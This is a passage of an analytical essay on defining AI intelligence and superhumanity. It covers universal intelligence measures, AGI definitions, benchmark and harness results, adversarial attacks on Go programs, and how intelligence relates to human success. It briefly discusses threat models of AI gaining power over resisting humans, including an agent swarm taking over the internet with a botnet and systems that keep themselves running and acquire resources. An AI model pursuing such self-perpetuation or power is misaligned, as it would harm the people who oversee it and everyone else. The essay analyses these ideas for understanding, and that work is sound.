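| Maze | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Market | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Total for A | | | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| Total for B | | | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A is more intelligent on machine 1 and B is more intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed in any way.

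Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be when the machine is unrestricted. In its example, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. Some machines give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. On such a machine, an agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. Since the choice of machine can make either action the right one, even AIXI can score near zero.

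They can also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's starting beliefs. If AIXI begins almost certain that any departure from some prescribed behaviour leads to hell, it will stick to that behaviour as long as it expects even a small reward from it, and so never learn that the belief was false. If the behaviour is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the lowest possible value on the original machine. And for any behaviour a program can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a machine that gives that behaviour almost the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

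Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's complexity, whatever the program describes, but even ten bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. This does little harm in pure prediction because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, a change of machine adds only a fixed number of wrong predictions. A forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast, but an agent may never get the evidence to correct a mistake, because it doesn't find out what is behind a door it never opens.

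### Can anyone choose the right machine?

One could object that the rigged machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other, but the calculation has no solution. Hutter had suggested accepting only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but Leike and Hutter reply that someone then has to choose the standard machine. Even requiring short programs in both directions might not exclude the rigged machines. By their figures, a machine that uses a threat to make AIXI follow a prescribed behaviour whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 can imitate the ordinary machine with about ten extra bits. The ordinary machine can also imitate the rigged one with a short program if the prescribed behaviour is simple.

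Another option is to test only whether an agent eventually learns to do as well as possible, since this test does not depend on the machine. One known agent passes a weak version, but it must explore so much that it takes actions it predicts will probably be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also pass by walking into a trap, even though it then does badly, because no agent stuck there could do better.

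Avoiding weights altogether would be better still. If A had beaten B in all three environments, no choice of machine could have put B ahead. But no agent beats another in every computable environment, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. An agent can beat another on every task in a limited list, so a claim that an AI system beats every human at everything on a given list needs no weights, although someone still has to choose the tasks.

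Leike and Hutter's result doesn't show that rankings would differ wildly between sensible machines. A random agent will probably score near the bottom on any machine a computer scientist would choose. But when two agents are good at different things, as people and language models are, a small change in the weights can change which one scores higher, and nothing in the formula favors one set of weights over another.

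A high universal score may also be a poor predictor of success on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would drive better, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, makes universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, no learning or search method beats another on average across all possible problems.

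Suppose a quiz has two yes-or-no questions left, so the answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four are equally likely, someone who guesses yes both times gets 2, 1, 1 or 0 right, which averages 1. Someone who guesses yes and then no gets 1, 2, 0 or 1 right, which also averages 1. Every other way of guessing gives the same average. Knowing that the previous thousand answers were all yes wouldn't help, because the four possibilities would still be equally likely.

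Now suppose the quiz has a pattern, so that after a run of yeses, the next two answers have a 70 per cent chance of being yes-yes, and the other three possible pairs have a 10 per cent chance each. Guessing yes twice gets 1.6 answers right on average, compared with 0.4 for guessing no twice.

The theorem depends on treating all possible problems as equally likely, including the vast majority in which the past can't be used to predict the future. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which gives environments unequal weights. Chollet (2019) similarly argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that real-world problems are far from a random sample of all possible problems, because the universe has particular laws of physics. In a world with so much structure, one learner can be better than another at a very wide range of tasks.

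The theorem does mean that every learner has to make assumptions and will do badly where they are false. Chollet points out that people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest algorithms when asked for the longest route. Human brains evolved to find their way around, and people have rarely needed the longest route.

### Skill that money can buy

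Chollet, then at Google, objected that AI researchers often treat skill as a sign of intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a machine, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data.

His main example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

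Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from the familiar ones. In his formal version, the system learns a task and then produces a "skill program", which responds to new situations on its own. He attributes the intelligence to the process that produced the program, and writes that a finished chess program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a mathematical proof.

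Carla, the restaurant's fast learner, has this kind of intelligence. But if she had already spent ten years at a similar grill, learning this one in two days would be much less impressive. Unlike a simple count of days, Chollet's definition accounts for that prior experience.

To compare machines with people fairly, he wants tests that rely only on knowledge humans are probably born with. His list covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. His ARC puzzles use these and avoid language and schooling. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. In his view a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and at present the tasks that matter to humans are the only range anyone can sensibly assess. (His mathematics still assumes a fixed reference machine, so that choice hasn't gone away.)

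Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one form of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark for this definition may instead measure skill at one class of abstract puzzle.

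Legg and Hutter had already argued against putting efficiency into the definition, at least where computing power is concerned. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. (They do count learning quickly from data, since slow learners miss out on rewards.)

For step 2 of the argument about power, a system's skill matters more than how the system acquired it. A system that developers made superhuman at hacking by training it on a huge amount of data could count as unintelligent by Chollet's definition and still do a lot of damage, as long as the task stayed the same.

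### "Complete BS"

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because we lack the memory and speed to search enough possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in reply that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

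Hassabis, whom Elon Musk supported, conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

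LeCun replied in February 2026, with three co-authors. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) denies that humans are general in either of Hassabis's senses. According to the paper, it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to do whatever a Turing machine can. Even if they are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The paper argues that we feel general because we don't notice our blind spots.

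Turing-completeness in principle proves very little about intelligence. A patient person with unlimited paper can carry out any computer program by hand, but so could an old pocket computer with unlimited memory, and nobody would call that computer generally intelligent. Following a program is also much easier than finding the right one, which is what learning requires. Time matters too. If a chess program examines ten million positions a second and a person needs a minute to work through each one on paper, the person would need 19 years without a break to reproduce one second of the program's work.

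But if handling only a tiny fraction of possible problems makes an intelligence specialised, then every possible intelligence is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes people from pocket calculators. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, for example, allow 1,024 combinations, and the number of ways to sort these into sick and healthy has 309 digits. Almost all of these sortings have no pattern, so a learner would have to memorise them one combination at a time. Any finite machine can handle only a tiny fraction of such problems.

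Intelligence can be general in the ordinary sense without being universal. Dimitri, the restaurant's all-rounder, can't fly a helicopter, but he still has a wider range of skills than the other three. Chess is a strange example for LeCun's side, because computers playing better doesn't show that human ability is narrow. Legg and Hutter used the same game to make nearly the opposite point. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

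Much of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of a word. Goldfeder and colleagues call the human ability to adapt "incredible", but only within the range of tasks that people evolved to address. That limit is a substantive disagreement, and their position on it seems weaker, since people did not evolve to solve linear algebra problems or play the piano. Chollet, who also thinks humans are highly specialised, finds it remarkable how far human abilities extend beyond the tasks that shaped them.

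### General at what?

Generality seems to come in degrees and always to be relative to a set of tasks. Majumdar (2026) formalizes this in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that the claim that a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI) is undefined, rather than false, until somebody specifies the family of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. "It can solve any problem" fails as a definition because no program can solve some problems. For instance, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If the definition excludes such problems, whether a system qualifies depends on which problems remain.

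Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This result comes partly from treating AGI as a pass-or-fail label. Suppose a system scores exactly the pass mark, an average of 90 per cent. If one task in a thousand is replaced with a task it fails, the system no longer passes, although its average has fallen by at most 0.1 percentage points. The change would matter much more if it affected a large share of the tasks, or if the rare failures were disastrous.

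He also shows that no program can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. This limit also applies to a system certifying itself. He concludes that plans for self-improving AI are ill-posed if they rely on such certificates. The result rules out infallible certificates but not ordinary testing. Engineers can't prove that every possible program is free of bugs either, but they can still test a particular program, and a system could improve its successors based on good test results.

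### Superhuman without being general

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. Their definition is close to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance as the standard.

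They expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem in support, and restate it as the claim that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a different argument from the theorem, and it assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. The paper notes that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share some structure, and can harm it when they compete.

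SAI doesn't solve the problem of weights either. A system may learn languages quickly and carpentry slowly, so its overall speed depends on which tasks count and how much. The definition counts only useful tasks, and the paper leaves the meaning of "useful" for others to decide.

The paper offers little reassurance to anyone worried about step 1. If human ability is a specialised product of evolution, there's no reason it should be the limit, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that AI can surpass it by practising against itself or exploring simulations, without imitating people. A system that met their definition and had the time and resources to adapt to one human task after another would come very close to what Bostrom calls a superintelligence, as would a group of specialised systems that could be made to work together.

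## What would it mean for an AI to surpass humans across domains?

Even with an agreed list of tasks, "AI will surpass humans" can mean three things. It can mean dominance, where an AI does at least as well as people at every task and better at some. It can mean a higher average across tasks, which requires deciding how much each task counts. Or it can mean reaching a threshold, where the AI is good enough at the tasks a particular purpose requires.

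Suppose an AI and a human expert take tests of four kinds of work, each marked out of 100.

| Task | AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Coding | 90 | 60 |
| Physical work | 10 | 90 |
| Learning on the job | 30 | 80 |
| Average with equal weights | 56.25 | 72.5 |
| Average with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 | 78 | 65 |

Neither the expert nor the AI dominates the other. The expert has the higher average if the four tasks count equally, but the AI does if mathematics and coding count for 40 per cent each. A software firm might prefer the second set of weights, but a building firm wouldn't. If mathematics and coding have the same weight as each other, and so do the other two tasks, the AI has the higher average when mathematics and coding together make up more than two-thirds of the total weight. Legg and Hutter's universal measure had a similar weakness, although a firm's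 purpose can justify its weights.

An average also depends on how hard the tests are. If the examiner replaced the mathematics test with one so easy that both candidates scored 100, the expert would also win under the software firm's weights, by 81 to 80, even though neither candidate's abilities had changed.

Dominance avoids the problem because an AI that did at least as well as the expert in every row would score at least as high overall, whatever the weights. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) applies this idea to games, defining a superhuman AI as one that outperforms the human player in at least one game and never does worse in any other. Human experts must also not judge its play below average in any game, since a strategy that works against a perfectly rational opponent may do badly among ordinary people. But a single exception refutes a claim of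 dominance, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all domains".

A threshold claim requires much less, only that the AI be good enough at the abilities some purpose needs. If the purpose needs scores of at least 80 in mathematics and 80 in coding, the AI in the table qualifies and the expert doesn't, whatever their other scores are. If it also needs 50 in physical work, the AI fails, unless it can pay somebody to do that part. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before a system with the full range of human abilities. One could engineer and produce a pathogen that might cause a pandemic, another could run a cyber campaign against power grids, and a third could keep itself running indefinitely and acquire resources.

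So the argument about power may only require an AI that can do whatever it takes to gain power over humans who resist, rather than one that is more intelligent than humans overall. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet concerns this kind of ability. But anyone making the argument then has to specify which tasks are necessary, and a system that can't do one of them, or otherwise get it done, will fail however well it does the others.

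### Which humans?

Whether "AI beats humans at contracts" is true depends on what the writer is comparing the AI with. Suppose an AI drafts commercial contracts about as well as a specialist, such as a lawyer with five years' experience. It is far better than the median adult, who has never drafted one. But it is worse than a large law firm, where partners check the drafts and someone knows Brazilian tax law, and worse still than the whole legal profession with its libraries and software.

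Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything, because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools. That seems too strict, since anyone can specify which group of people they mean. But the choice of group matters, and even the best person in the world doesn't always set a high standard. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards.

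*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses two very different human baselines. Its AGI performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform, in perhaps a tenth of the time, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, which adds up to hundreds of thousands of years of expert work.

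The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues impose the limit because tools make people more capable, so the human bar keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building one and asking it to do the task. The limit makes sense in a definition, but in a real struggle for power nobody would have to give up their phones, their firewalls or their own AI systems. (Whether people could rely on those AI systems is another matter.)

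It is also unclear what should count as one AI. A program can run as many copies at once, and the copies can share what they learn, so Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. It would be odd to compare millions of instances with one person. They also suggest that a system that only equalled human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, with a range no person has.

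### Ten abilities, ten points each

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of human test results. They chose ten abilities from the theory, excluding physical skills such as motor control, and made each worth 10 points. They then scored two of OpenAI's models on this test.

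| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is an average, so it depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 74 if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together had 60 per cent of the weight, and 46 if they had 10 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 while being unable to store any new memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

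A system can score 100 only with full marks in every area, so the weights don't matter at that score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accordingly treats the definition as requiring parity across all of them. The total can therefore rise while a system gets no closer to parity in its weakest area. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, the total more than doubled while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which would be a reason to look at the lowest score rather than the sum.

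Developers can hide such a weakness for a while. Many do this by giving a model a very large working memory. For example, they let it read all of a company's code each time, so it seems to remember a project it has never stored. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions" and argue that they break down on work that builds up over days or weeks. But a workaround that does the job is enough for a threshold claim, even if it is clumsy.

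A score of 100 is also beyond most well-educated adults. The paper says it represents someone who has mastered every area, and that a college degree isn't enough. The paper's scores date from October 2025, when it said no AI was likely to reach 100 within a year.

### The levels of AGI

An earlier proposal, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoided a single pass mark by rating AI systems on how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the performance scale. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

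*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale's original examples. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, counted as narrow virtuosos. No general system had passed the lowest level, and according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), this was still true of the language models of about 2024. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scale has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed adding five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

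The percentiles also compare the AI with a different group of skilled people for each task. A skilled plumber is rarely also a skilled translator, so hardly anyone would count as competent across most tasks. An AI that reached this level would already have a wider range of skills than almost any individual.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the levels and proposes a profile of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. For each faculty, the profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, working on the same tasks with the same tools. So far the proposal has no results, only profiles of three imaginary systems.

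Burnell and colleagues single out systems that beat the median person on all ten faculties, and systems that reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Few people would meet even the first standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. If scores followed bell curves and correlated at 0.5, about the usual figure for human tests, one person in 11 would be. Most people would therefore fall below the median on at least one faculty, which in a system Burnell and colleagues would call a significant cognitive weakness.

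### A mathematics test with nothing left to solve

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the tier, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38 per cent for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because only the last is from the corrected version of FrontierMath, which Epoch released in June 2026 because 42 per cent of all the problems had errors.

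OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. The difference could be chance, but if OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, we would expect it to do better on the 28.

Astra's result probably puts it ahead of any single mathematician on this test, since few people, if any, could solve so many hard problems from different branches of mathematics. But at best it equals humanity as a whole. Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so a perfect score can't show that a machine knows more mathematics than all of them together.

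To go beyond what mathematicians have achieved, an AI has to prove something nobody has proved. Genewein and colleagues mention several candidates, including an OpenAI result about the equations that describe moving fluids and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. If the results hold up, AI will have met that standard, at least on those problems. But they cover only the first row of the table of tasks and are not evidence about physical work or learning on the job.

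### 62.7 or 99.9 per cent?

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing learning on the job. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

The difference is in the harness, the software that passes each position to the model and sends its moves back. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the other harness, the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official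 harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 percentage points more than with maximum effort and the standard harness. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that Sol's score came from the standard harness.

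Which score should count depends on what is being compared. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember their reasoning between moves, while the standard harness makes Astra forget its reasoning after each move and start again from a page of notes. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they admit that a model would then seem to become more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

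ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that each person solved all of them. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

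On this measure, Astra learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical successful human player. People were still far cheaper, earning roughly $13 for each game they attempted, whereas Astra's cheapest run through the test set cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and fixed goals.

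### Losing to a bad player

Go has been the standard example of a game that machines play better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. They won more than 97 per cent of their games against it while it was running at superhuman strength. They win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Typically, they get it to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

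*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the adversaries. KataGo beats strong humans, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversaries, which beat KataGo, so no ranking from worst to best fits all four results. Even for a single game such as Go, a claim of dominance has to specify the opponents and whether they have had time to look for weaknesses.

Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, training against a series of new adversaries, and changing the network's design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

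An AI that outmanoeuvred people in most conflicts might likewise lose to someone who had found its blind spot. This is limited comfort, because the adversaries could practise against KataGo, and people resisting an AI that sought power might not be able to practise first.

### From better to higher

"Superior" can mean better at a task, but also higher in rank or worth. The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that people have long used claims of superior intelligence to justify claims of higher rank or worth. Aristotle thought that people with foresight were natural masters and that those fit only for bodily work were natural slaves. Men later used women's supposed lack of reason to justify excluding them from public life, and colonial powers made a similar argument about the peoples they conquered. In the twentieth century, intelligence tests gave racism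 a scientific appearance. Cave thinks that equating intelligence with dominance also encourages fear of superintelligence, because people who believe the more intelligent are entitled to rule will expect a more intelligent machine to rule them.

This may explain why some people find the five-step argument convincing, but it doesn't refute the argument. The argument is about what an AI system could and would do, not what it would have a right to do. Someone who thinks that all people have equal worth and that machines have none can therefore accept all five steps.

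Cave's history does count against the argument that an AI should make our decisions because it is more intelligent than we are. That argument needs a further premise about who ought to rule, which no test score can establish. The history is also a reason to be careful with step 2, the claim that more intelligence brings more ability to achieve ends. People who held power had a motive to attribute it to their intelligence, whether or not that was how they got it.

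## Do more intelligent people and species get more of what they want?

Under some definitions of intelligence, powerful people are automatically intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

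Under such a definition, step 2 of the argument means only that those who can achieve more can achieve more. To make it a claim that could be false, researchers have to measure intelligence separately from success, for instance with a test, and then see how high scorers fare in life.

Patel may concede too much, though. Stalin got his way in one country, where his office gave him command of an army and a secret police. Legg and Hutter's measure averages over many environments, and an agent can't carry such resources from one to the next. To compare Stalin with a physicist this way, we would have to give them the same resources and put them in many different situations, such as a shipwreck, a bankrupt shop and a city where they don't speak the language. Stalin might do well, but we can't infer that from his record in the Kremlin.

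In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding distinguishes cognitive abilities from the general ability to achieve goals. If we all woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he points out, our cars would drive no faster than before. He complains that people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which makes it sound all-powerful, and then treat progress in cognitive skills as if it were progress in that general ability.

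Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and "the physicists are not running the world". Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on tasks like coding, and he doesn't think that kind of intelligence has much to do with power. (He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height, but he has no data on this.)

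A commenter replied that a genius in physics may be an idiot about people, while Trump has authority but little sense of what physics and technology would let him do with it. The commenter added that an AI could combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a good answer to the point about physicists, but the commenter doesn't explain how the AI would get people to accept its authority or manage without authority.

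### Test scores and careers

Psychologists and sociologists have compared people's test scores with their later lives in hundreds of studies. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collects the averages. Its figures for education, occupation and income come from Tarmo Strenze's own 2007 meta-analysis, which statistically combined earlier studies that had followed people over time. The education figure draws on 59 studies and 84,828 people. The paper's remaining figures come from other researchers' meta-analyses.

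| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the higher scorer of two people has more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 69% |
| Occupational status | 0.43 | 64% |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 58% |
| Income | 0.20 | 56% |
| Success in negotiations | 0.07 | 52% |
| Happiness | 0.05 | 52% |
| Number of children | −0.11 | 46% |

The last column converts the correlations into probabilities, assuming that every variable follows a bell curve. If we pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher score earns more, we will win only slightly more than half the time. Intelligence is still among the better predictors of income. Parental income predicts it equally well, with a correlation of 0.20, and the personality traits in Strenze's comparison predict it less well.

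A correlation doesn't establish that intelligence brings success. Prosperous parents might give their children both high scores and good careers. Schools and employers might also select people by their scores, so a high score would help people regardless of what it measures. Strenze concludes that intelligence and family background each have their own effect, because test scores usually still predict success among people with similar parents, and family background still matters among people with similar scores. He found only one published study that tested whether selection explains the correlation. This gap matters when applying the figures to AI, because a machine would get only the part of the advantage that comes from solving problems better, not the part that comes from prosperous parents or a place at a famous university.

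These studies also don't measure whether people get what they want. Strenze defines success as whatever a society generally considers desirable. A brilliant woman who achieves her goal of teaching in a village school lowers the correlation between intelligence and income.

### Sweden against its neighbours

The highest-paid people are not necessarily the most intelligent. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their cognitive ability, as measured by the compulsory test for military service. Ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that people with extraordinary wages are no "more deserving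 than those who earn only half those wages".

According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, the study also found that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament have nothing to do with cognitive ability. All of these groups could still score well above the average voter.

Marko Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts. The results for the bottom 90 per cent of earners were very similar in the two countries. Among the top 10 per cent, Finnish scores rose more and more steeply instead of levelling off. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, then used data on more than 350,000 men each from Finland and Norway, and found the same shape in both. The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation higher than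 men in the middle, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent.

Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) presents this as support for the claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are "extremely smart". That claim is too strong, because the average score of the top 1 per cent of earners in Terviö's data was at the 80th percentile, so roughly one conscript in five outscored a typical top earner.

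Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. He suggests that they may draw the line between wages and capital income differently. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that ability predicts Swedish men's capital income about three times as strongly as their earnings from work. If the ablest top earners in Sweden take much of their income as dividends and capital gains, a study of wages would understate their income. Terviö also wonders whether future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously.

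Even a real plateau wouldn't mean that extra ability is useless. Suppose half of a company's directors are its best former engineers and the other half are the owner's relatives. The average director might then be no smarter than the average engineer, yet being a very smart engineer would still be a good way to become a director. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able the top earners are. Terviö looked instead at how much the most able men earn, and found that average earnings rose all the way up the ability scale.

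### One in a hundred and one in 10,000

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who did extraordinarily well as children on tests meant for much older pupils. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* draws on the study to reject the idea that ability stops mattering above some level. Even within the top 1 per cent in quantitative reasoning, differences in ability were associated with differences in education, careers and creative work decades later. The level of ability predicted how much people achieved, while the mix of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicted the field they achieved it in.

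Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) summarise the later achievements of an even more select group, 320 people assessed before age 13 as in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning (Thompson, 2016). By age 38, 44 per cent had doctorates, 15 per cent held patents and 7.5 per cent had tenure at research-intensive universities. About a quarter of the study's earlier groups, who were in the top 1 per cent, had earned doctorates.

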